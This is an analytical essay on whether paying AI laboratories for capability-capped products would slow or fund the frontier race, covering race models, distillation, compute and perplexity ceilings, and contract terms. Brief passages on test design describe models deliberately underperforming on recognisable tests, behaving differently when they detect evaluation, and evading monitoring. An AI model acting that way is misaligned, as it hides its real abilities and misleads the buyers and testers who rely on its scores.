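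A laboratory also doesn't need to sell a model widely to benefit from it. When Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, it gave up revenue from most customers but could still use the model itself. With $122 billion in hand, it could have paid for more than five years of compute at the second quarter's rate, though its spending is growing much too fast for the money to last that long.

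Outsiders would also find this use hard to measure. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its estimate that about 6 percent of research compute went to safety relies on one week of approximate labels. A health ministry could know exactly how many records its capped model had coded without knowing how much work a stronger model in the same data centre was doing on its own successor.

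## Would guaranteed purchases pay for a faster race?

A laboratory that supplies capped AI can use the profits, technical lessons and new data centres to build its next frontier model, and its buyers might never notice. They would then be paying for the race they hoped to slow. Whether this happens depends largely on what currently limits frontier work. Extra money, for example, helps a laboratory that lacks funds but may do little for one that lacks chips.

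### What drug companies did with a windfall

Drug companies provide good evidence on what firms do with extra income from an old product. In 2003 the US Congress expanded Medicare to cover prescription drugs that older people take at home, starting in 2006, so companies that sold drugs to older people could expect to earn more from their existing products. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou examined what 270 companies chose to develop next.

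The expansion also gave companies more reason to invent drugs for older people, so the economists had to separate the effect of income from the effect of demand. Suppose two companies each sell one drug used mostly by older patients and one used mostly by younger patients. Each company has one patent with years left and one about to expire. If the first company's longer patent covers its drug for older patients and the second's covers its drug for younger patients, the first gains much more income from the expansion, although both have the same reason to invent new drugs for older patients.

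Companies whose exposure to the extra income was one standard deviation higher started developing 11 percent more drugs. The increase came from chemically novel drugs, with no clear rise in close copies of existing ones. A drug one standard deviation more novel was 24 percent less likely to win approval, but its patents were worth about 10 percent more. The companies also developed more drugs for children, whom the expansion didn't cover, so new demand can't explain the whole increase.

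A laboratory could use the profit from a medical coding contract in the same way, to pay for a frontier training run that might fail. It might even start the run before the profit arrives. The drug companies started developing more drugs in 2004, two years before the main benefit began, apparently because they expected the income. A laboratory with a guaranteed purchase could likewise expect income from the day the parties sign.

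But the response came mainly from companies with little cash for their size. Companies with above-average cash holdings showed no statistically significant increase, though the difference between the two groups wasn't always significant. Anthropic has large cash reserves, so it looks much more like the cash-rich companies. Investors have also been eager to fund frontier AI, whereas Krieger and colleagues think drug companies neglect novel drugs partly because outside funding for risky projects is expensive.

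This reply is weaker for OpenAI, which still spends far more than it earns, and weaker still for a smaller developer trying to catch up. Even a rich laboratory may care about risk, because in the economists' explanation a company avoids ambitious projects if it fears that a few failures would force it to raise more money on bad terms. Anthropic can't cancel most of its orders for compute, so it has to worry about a fall in sales. A guaranteed purchase would reduce that worry and make it safer to order more chips. On this point a prize or an AMC is better for the buyer, because the laboratory can't count on the money.

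### What moves between capped and frontier models

Developers use large models to make many of their small ones. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap, fast model it announced in May 2024, by distilling the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large reasoning model, R1.

DeepSeek also tried to train a small model without R1's help, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. That model solved 47 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest, while a model of the same size distilled from R1 solved 73 percent. A firm that wants to sell a good capped system therefore has a reason to own a strong model first.

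Distillation can make frontier training more profitable, since each capped product is another use for the frontier model it was distilled from. The effect depends on what the buyer orders. A supplier can keep using an old teacher model if the health ministry wants the same coding model for ten years. But if the ministry wants fewer errors every year, the supplier may profit from training a better teacher each year, even though the cap on the product's general capabilities stays the same.

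Methods for running models cheaply can help frontier work more directly. In 2024 DeepSeek redesigned how its models keep track of the text they are processing, which cut the memory this takes by 93 percent compared with its earlier model. It then used the same design in the large model from which it built R1. Lower running costs also matter for reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce many attempts. A supplier paid a fixed price per medical record has a strong incentive to find such methods, and can use them in its next frontier training run.

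Customer data is less certain to help. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to let it train on their conversations, but the change did not cover business customers. A hospital could likewise insist that its data not be used for training. But its supplier would still learn which records the model got wrong, and the Chinese facial-recognition companies showed how useful government work can be for other products.

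A data centre can outlast the contract that justified it. Anthropic can move its compute between uses but, as Gan notes, it warns in its share prospectus that it could be left with unsuitable leased or dedicated equipment if its needs change. Equipment chosen for a small coding model may be a poor fit for a huge training run, but it could still produce the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

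A laboratory that already serves thousands of businesses probably learns little from one more contract. A company just behind the frontier would gain more from its first big customer. A buyer that avoids the leaders to keep money out of the race may therefore help a new competitor join it.

### Would serving hospitals slow down training?

While chips are scarce, a laboratory that uses them to code medical records has fewer left to train its next model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan assumes a hypothetical laboratory that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.

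A second paper gives a way to estimate what a contract would do to the pace of research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. With 50 percent of compute in capability research, this takes 18 months. If the share is x percent instead, the formula in the paper reduces to:

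Months = 12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x))

Halving the research share to 25 percent adds only about four months. The delay is short because research speed rises with the square root of compute, and the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

Suppose a contract for capped AI needs 5 of every 100 units of the laboratory's compute. Gan's assumptions give these results:

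| Where the laboratory finds the 5 units | Takeoff period | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 18.6 months | None on safety research |
| Other customers | 18 months | Other customers get less |
| Safety research | 18 months | Safety researchers learn half as fast |
| It buys 10 new units and puts the other 5 into capability research | 17.5 months | The laboratory ends up larger |

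The buyer hopes for the outcome in the first row, but the laboratory will give up whatever it values least. Gan inferred from Anthropic's chip shortage that the company values research compute more than the sales it turns away. If so, a new contract would mostly displace other customers. The outcome in the third row is worse for the buyer than having no contract, and an ordinary purchase contract doesn't rule it out.

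The chip shortage may also ease, because a five-year order gives the laboratory time to buy chips and a reason to buy more than the order needs. Orders for capped AI could still slow training across the industry by making chips more expensive, but only if they were large compared with all other demand for chips.

A buyer worried about safety might do better to pay for safety research. In one of Gan's scenarios, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the laboratory uses the freed compute for safety, mostly early on. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Each new capability still arrives on the same date, so this wouldn't meet the buyer's original aim of slowing the frontier. Gan also finds that once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, moving compute to safety from that research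 sacrifices less than moving it from customer services.

### A model of three racing laboratories

Profits and chips may matter less than fear of a competitor. In Gan's model of the race, three laboratories each choose how much compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and earlier arrival improves a laboratory's chance of winning it. Each laboratory tries to maximise:

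e<sup>−H</sup> × e<sup>−rT</sup> × (Πp + B)

H is the total danger that all three laboratories create, so e<sup>−H</sup> is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the number of months the laboratory takes to finish, and r discounts later income by 0.25 percent for each month of delay. Π is the prize, p is the laboratory's chance of winning it, and B is what the business is worth without the prize. A one-year lead over two equal rivals raises p from 33 to 55 percent.

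Delay has a benefit in this model, because safety researchers keep learning and make every later system less dangerous. If one rule bound all three laboratories, they would accept another month's delay whenever it reduced H by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for the later income. A racing laboratory asks for far more:

3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

The first term is three times larger than under the common rule because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The second term comes from the contest and equals the value of a month's lead (0.075) times the number of rivals (2) times the prize's share of the industry's total value (0.5). Together, the two terms make a racing laboratory 33 times as reluctant to wait.

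| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| The same, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Two laboratories race | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
| Four laboratories race | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |

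The common rule is the one that maximises the laboratories' joint value. The 18 months for racing and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose to put half their compute into research. The 69-month figure is a result that depends on these inputs. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and the contest accounts for less of the difference.

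The last two rows suggest that paying newcomers is dangerous if one of them uses its earnings to become a fourth frontier laboratory, because the others then race harder. A supplier that stays below the ceiling doesn't enter the frontier race. In another version of the model, where each additional laboratory adds its own risk, the laboratories don't always race harder as their number grows, but total risk still rises with each added laboratory, up to the five that Gan tested.

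### Paying one laboratory to hold back

Suppose a buyer persuades one of the three to cut its research to 0.06 percent, the limit under the common rule. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction when the rule binds all three. A milder limit of 10 percent lowers the probability only to 68 percent, though that is a slightly larger share of the reduction from a common 10 percent limit.

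When one laboratory slows down, its rivals won't necessarily do the same. In Gan's main case, they don't respond to a very small slowdown. If the prize were smaller compared with what a laboratory keeps after losing, they would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

A laboratory that accepts a limit also falls behind, which may be dangerous in itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. Executives have more at stake than players in an experiment, but a buyer should worry that a restrained laboratory might spend less time on safety.

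Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. In practice, laboratories publish after delays and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### The missing customer

Gan's race model can't directly test a promise to buy capped AI, because serving customers uses compute but the income from it doesn't count towards a laboratory's payoff. When four laboratories race in the model, they put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety, and none into serving customers. A real laboratory needs revenue to pay for its chips. The model therefore leaves out both the cash that purchases would provide and the incentive they would create to keep some chips away from research.

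In the model, purchases could raise B, the value a laboratory keeps even if it loses. Buyers would have to promise to keep buying from all three laboratories whoever won, which would make winning less important. Gan shows that if the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing laboratories would put only 8.4 percent of their compute into research and the risk would fall to 49 percent.

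But the purchases would have to be enormous. In the main case the prize is three times B, so a laboratory with a one-in-three chance of winning is worth about 2B. If that equals the $1.4 trillion at the top of Anthropic's price range, B is $700 billion. B would have to triple to reduce the expected prize to a quarter of the laboratory's value, so each laboratory would need contracts that yield $1.4 trillion in profit. This estimate is rough because the model was built for another purpose, but the sum is far more than any likely buyer could provide.

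In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), capability does earn profits, but only once a firm puts it to use, some time after developing it. According to Gan's summary, two firms in the model race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. They are a problem for a purchase scheme too, because the buyer and the seller's rivals would see the capped product but not the models still inside the laboratory.

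### What the White House Accord leaves alone

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to set up controls that monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, use an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI.

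Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from getting ahead. The accord could lower the risk by increasing safety work, but the laboratories may respond by racing faster. In the model, if every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, capability research would also rise, from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited research.

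Part of this response comes from leaving out customer income. A split of 25 percent for safety and 75 percent for research leaves nothing for customers, which no commercial laboratory would accept. Gan's other test is more believable. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the laboratories raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which cancels about a quarter of the safety gain.

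A contract for capped AI could have the same weakness as the accord. If the ministry paid extra for audits and careful testing of its coding model, it would probably get a safer coding model, but the supplier would still have the same reasons to hurry with its next frontier model.

### When rewards make a race safer

In other models, money can change how carefully developers work. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes two teams racing towards a large prize. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

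Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above 78 percent, teams tend to take precautions on their own. If it is below 33 percent, everyone is better off moving fast. Between these limits, the teams would do better if they all took precautions, but competition pushes them to skip them.

A reward in this model is help that one safe team gives another, such as knowledge or staff. It makes the receiver faster and the giver slower. Rewarding teams do better than reckless ones when the risk of disaster is above:

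1 − (1 + speed gained − speed lost) / (3 × speed of an unsafe team)

If the receiver gains 3 units of speed and the giver loses 1.5, the limit falls from 78 to about 44 percent, so safety can win in many more cases. If the giver loses as much speed as the receiver gains, the limit stays at 78 percent. Han and colleagues found that slowing down unsafe teams usually works at least as well as giving rewards, except when a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the receiver much more.

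Even a successful reward has a drawback for a buyer of capped AI, because it works by making careful teams faster. That suits someone who wants powerful AI built soon and safely, but not someone who wants it later.

The model also includes ordinary market income, which the teams share in proportion to their speed. With the numbers in the paper, a market worth 4 per round pays an unsafe team 2.4 and its safe rival 1.6, and the safe team then spends 1 on precautions. Buying from whoever has a product ready therefore favours the unsafe team. A buyer could limit its orders to safe teams, but the final prize is worth an average of 100 per round, so an income of 4 hardly matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) later extended the model and left market income out of its table of payoffs because it didn't affect the results.

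Sharing the prize is more promising. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by AI firms to give away part of any extremely large profits. In its model, the leading firm is only as careful as its lead allows. The firm's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by how much firms dislike losing, up to a maximum of 100 percent. If the lead is 0.2 and the dislike of losing is 0.8, that chance is 25 percent.

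If the winner must give half the prize to causes that every firm values at 80 percent of having the money itself, losing becomes less painful. The dislike falls to about 0.44, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45 percent. An ordinary purchase contract doesn't have this effect, because it leaves the winner's prize as large as before. Firms in the model gain most from joining the agreement when the race is most dangerous, as long as they trust one another to pay.

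### Cheaper chips and safer AI

A large purchase scheme could change what frontier laboratories pay for compute. It might raise the price by using up chips, or lower a supplier's costs by helping it borrow for new data centres. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled both kinds of change in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win the race, and safety, which helps everyone avoid disaster.

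Whether cheaper compute makes such a race safer depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose performance and safety each rise with the square root of the compute spent on them, and the odds of avoiding disaster start at 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance. If safety becomes harder in proportion to the square of performance, doubling all compute lowers that chance to about 74 percent. If it becomes harder only with the square root of performance, the chance rises to about 83 percent. A scheme that made chips more expensive for everyone would therefore increase safety in the first case and reduce it in the second.

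Jensen and colleagues found that the effect of subsidising a single developer can depend on the size of the subsidy. When safety is hard enough to achieve, a modest subsidy makes the race more dangerous because the developer spends much of it on performance. A huge subsidy makes the race very safe because the other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can concentrate on safety.

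This second result assumes that developers want only to beat each other and that a stronger system has no value beyond that, which fits frontier AI badly. The economists point out that a developer who values having advanced AI sooner might keep working toward it even without competition. A laboratory that plans to use its models to build better ones would have that reason to continue.

A buyer also cannot rely on choosing the most careful supplier. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping a developer who thinks safety is difficult works best if its rival thinks safety is almost effortless. When their views are closer, the same help can do harm. If one developer is more careful because it expects to lose more in a disaster, subsidising the other one is often safer, because the subsidy lets it take more care. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations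 of values but did not prove them in general.

### When would the frontier slow down?

The table sorts the conditions by their likely effect on frontier work, assuming the contract does not limit the seller's research unless stated otherwise.

| Frontier work | Conditions that make this likely |
|---|---|
| Slows | The contract needs researchers or chips that the laboratory can't replace, and the laboratory takes them from capability research. Capped products win customers who would have paid for frontier models. Buyers pay all the leading laboratories to limit their research together. |
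| Stays about the same | The laboratory can already pay for all the frontier research it wants. It buys extra chips for the contract or turns away other customers. The supplier is a separate firm that uses few scarce chips or researchers. |
| Speeds up | The laboratory is short of cash or worried about its fixed bills. Each new capped model needs a stronger frontier model as its teacher. The order pays for data centres that the laboratory also uses for training. The supplier grows into another frontier laboratory. |

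One contract can move through all three rows over time. In its first months, it might take engineers and chips away from research. By the second year, the lab would probably have hired more engineers and bought more chips to replace them. When the contract ended, the extra chips would be free for training.

The middle row seems most likely for Anthropic in late 2026, because the company has plenty of cash but too few chips, and it can turn away other customers before it cuts research. OpenAI is losing money and its sales have stalled, so the same guaranteed order is more likely to fund frontier work it would otherwise have to postpone.

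## How could a contract define the ceiling and bind the seller?

A laboratory short of cash may spend the profits from a capped system on frontier work unless its contract prevents this. The contract therefore has to restrict what the seller does with the money or with its other models, as well as keep the product below a capability ceiling. The product is easier to check than the seller's conduct, because independent testers can examine it before the buyer pays.

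### Counting the computation

A compute ceiling limits the number of arithmetic operations a seller may use to train a model. An auditor can estimate that number from records of the chips used and how long they ran, without judging what the model can do. But a seller could distil a much larger model into a small one and report only the small one's training, so the contract would have to count the larger model's training too.

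Compute ceilings also become outdated quickly as training software becomes more efficient, a trend that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, less than a tenth of Aguirre's proposed cap of 10<sup>27</sup>. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Anthropic once supported 10<sup>26</sup> as a starting point for regulation. Since June it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

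The strongest models may have used more compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models passed 10<sup>26</sup>. A buyer who relied on compute alone could still end up paying for a model near the frontier.

### Scores on a basket of tests

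A composite index combines the results of many tests into one score. It measures the finished model, including the effects of everything the developer did after the first stage of training, so it tracks what the buyer wants to limit more closely than compute does.

The supplier of a capped system would want a low test score, whereas developers usually want high scores and testers know how to look for inflated ones. The supplier could train the model to answer recognisable test questions badly while keeping its abilities for real work. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody trained them to. Testers would therefore need hidden questions and access to the model itself.

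Individual tests become less useful for setting a ceiling as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Models of very different ability therefore get similar scores near the top, and a ceiling set there wouldn't separate them.

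An index can avoid this by adding harder tests, but then a given score may no longer mean the same thing. The contract would therefore have to stick to one named version and specify who runs the tests. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, which relies mostly on internal tests, and the reference entry *Epoch AI* warns that scores from Anthropic's version aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

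A ceiling set at a fixed score soon falls behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The widening gap doesn't matter to a buyer who wants the product to stay weak, but it makes the product harder to sell.

### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, then:

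Log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>) / n

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 (a log-perplexity of about 0.69), as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability ceiling would be a minimum perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI laboratories agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

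Pachocki also published OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model held to a fixed ceiling could quickly fall behind the frontier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a capped model that matched the frontier when the buyer signed would be about 0.156 behind a year later, nearly twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

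Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but pointed out that perplexity reflects only pretraining. It misses whatever a model gains later from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's perplexity figures with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

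| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A ceiling of 0.89 would have excluded GPT-4.5 and admitted o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A buyer who had set a perplexity ceiling near GPT-4's level might have had to accept most of the progress between those two models.

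Kaplan had two further objections, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that a developer can easily make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. The second is that limiting only pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions.

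In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project give an extreme example of the first problem, a hypothetical model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might not be able to tell whether a developer had cheated by changing how its model divides text into tokens.

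Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity limits would be useful alongside other measures, since the industry could amend the standard when it found a loophole. A buyer with a five-year contract has less freedom to amend its terms. The buyer would also need a shared set of test passages, because each laboratory now measures perplexity on its own data. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could create this set fairly easily.

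Kaplan would track three other things: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to how much of the work on new models is done by AI. Capability after all training could serve as a ceiling for a medical coding model. How much AI speeds up research depends on what happens throughout a laboratory, so it belongs in a limit on the seller.

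### Ruling out abilities or subjects

A contract could instead list abilities the product must lack, such as planning virology experiments or breaking into computers. This targets the danger directly, but the list will omit dangers nobody has thought of and need additions as people discover them. A supplier could also teach the model to fail or refuse the listed tasks without removing the ability.

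A contract could instead confine the product to one domain, such as medical coding, so the model should do badly at everything else. This ceiling would need little updating, because medical coding stays much the same however strong frontier models become. But a supplier could put a powerful general model behind software that returns only billing codes. The product would look narrow to hospitals, which is another reason for testers to examine the model directly. The supplier might also try to widen the domain by arguing that good coding requires reading laboratory results, then research papers, then treatment guidelines.

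### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

Nvidia's chips for China show how closely a maker can fit a product to a written limit. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of AI chips that met thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips, as Nvidia's A100 did. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It later made the H800, a similar version of its next chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model from which it built R1.

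A year after the first rule, the government dropped the data-exchange threshold and tightened its limits on calculating power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's calculating speed but more and faster memory, so it was good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well.

Nvidia designed each chip to comply with the rule in force, giving up mainly what the government measured and keeping as much as it could of everything else. Japanese carmakers similarly build right up to the limits for small cars. The supplier of a capped model would have the same incentive. If the ceiling were a log-perplexity of 0.89, the supplier could put all its effort into reinforcement learning to improve the model.

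If the ministry could rewrite its rule after a year, the hold-up problem would return, because a supplier would fear that the ministry might lower the ceiling once the model was ready and then demand a discount. The ministry would do better to use several different measures from the start, so that a supplier can't satisfy them all by weakening the model in one way.

### Can a built-in limit survive more training?

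The simplest way to keep a model weak overall is to make it small and train it briefly. To keep it from learning about one subject, a developer can filter that subject out of the training data. The developer can also try to remove the knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. The buyer needs to know whether someone could restore the ability by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a modest amount of new data.

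For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They then tried to teach the models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it.

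In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported a more precise method that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, filtering tokens weakened medical ability about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have. It also did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. This precision matters for a coding model, which has to recognize the names of infections but doesn't have to explain how to grow viruses.

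Both experiments removed knowledge of a particular subject from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Keeping a model's general ability limited is harder. Claude Sonnet gained ten points between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in perplexity, which suggests that later training can add considerable ability. A supplier could deliver a weak model, collect the payment and then strengthen the same model for other customers.

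Testers can at least measure how easy that would be. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and tested it. A ministry's testers could do the same to a capped model within a fixed budget, and reject it if the fine-tuned version exceeded the ceiling.

### Why a fixed ceiling gets cheaper to reach

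*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND, is useful for thinking about a ceiling that stays fixed while technology improves. It models actors who acquire an AI capability when its value to them exceeds its cost. After someone demonstrates a capability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more and more actors find it worth having.

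Sytsma's framework is about keeping dangerous AI from untrustworthy actors, but the same reasoning applies to subsidies. A firm will build a capped model without help if it expects to earn more from hospitals than the model costs to develop. If not, the buyer has to cover the difference:

Subsidy needed = development cost − expected income after running costs

In this invented example, the cost of reaching the same ceiling falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. Income from hospitals also falls, because uncapped models keep improving and some customers choose them instead.

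| When the firm builds the model | Development cost | Expected income | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $200 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| In one year | $80 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| In two years | $32 million | $20 million | $12 million |
| In three years | $12.8 million | $10 million | $2.8 million |

The subsidy shrinks because the cost falls faster than the income. It could rise again if frontier models became so good that hospitals had to be paid to use anything else. If the offer stayed fixed at $160 million, a firm could wait a year and keep the extra $110 million. The ministry could prevent this by publishing a schedule of falling payments.

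A cheap ceiling limits how many engineers and chips a buyer can draw away from the frontier, because the $12.8 million model takes far fewer of them to develop than the $200 million one. But more firms can afford to build the cheaper model, so the buyer no longer needs to deal with a frontier laboratory.

### Buying only from firms outside the frontier

The buyer could refuse to deal with any company that trains frontier models. This answers much of the objection that the payments would fund the race to build such models. Makers of hospital software, university spin-offs and developers of small open models would gladly sign, because most of them have no frontier work to give up. For the same reason, the condition does little to slow frontier research.

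Some money could still reach the frontier laboratories. A supplier might pay one of them for access to a large model and train its own model on the answers (distillation), or rent chips from Google, which also trains frontier models. If a supplier spent 30 percent of a $200 million fund this way, frontier companies would receive $60 million. The contract could cap that share and forbid distillation from recent models.

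A frontier company might also set up a subsidiary to bid, or buy the supplier after it won the contract. The buyer could apply the condition to every company under the same ownership and demand its money back after a takeover. The buyer would need the same right if the supplier started its own frontier programme.

### Limiting everything the seller builds

The buyer could instead accept a frontier laboratory that promised to keep all its models below a stated limit during the contract. This limit could be much higher than the product's ceiling, but it would have to cover models the laboratory never sells. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one scores well above the company's best public model.

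The firms most eager to sign would be those that didn't expect to reach the limit anyway. A laboratory that had fallen behind could be paid to give up a training run it couldn't afford. A leader would want compensation for losing its position, which could mean orders worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model without being paid to, but it chose how long to wait and knew it could end the delay.

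A signatory could obey the limit and still prepare to race. It could stop a training run just short of the limit and finish it the day after the contract ended. It could also keep looking for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang, and warn that a company could use it to catch up very quickly, or that rivals could steal it. If methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year, a laboratory that held back for two years would then have methods 6.25 times as efficient. The buyer could try to limit research on training methods as well, but a few researchers with a promising idea are much harder to detect than a large training run.

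Checking a firm-wide limit requires people inside the company. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit outside evaluators from several organisations. They would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and would monitor, among other things, how it divides its compute. A buyer could make each payment depend on their report. Even perfect checking would not restrain the seller's rivals, though, and in Gan's model one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

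### Capping or ring-fencing the profit

A buyer could let the laboratory keep its frontier programme but leave little profit to fund it. One common type of US government contract repays a supplier's costs and adds a fixed fee, which the law already caps at 10 percent of the estimated cost, or 15 percent for research. Under the 15 percent cap, a supplier paid $200 million could keep about $26 million as profit.

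Small firms and laboratories with idle chips might accept that, but a laboratory with too few chips, such as Anthropic, could earn far more by serving other customers.

A supplier could get round the cap by charging shared costs to the contract. It might count half the cost of training its new frontier model as a cost of developing the coding model, and the ministry would then be paying directly for frontier research. Auditors could reject that claim, but they would find it harder to judge how much of a shared engineer's time or a shared data centre should be charged to the contract.

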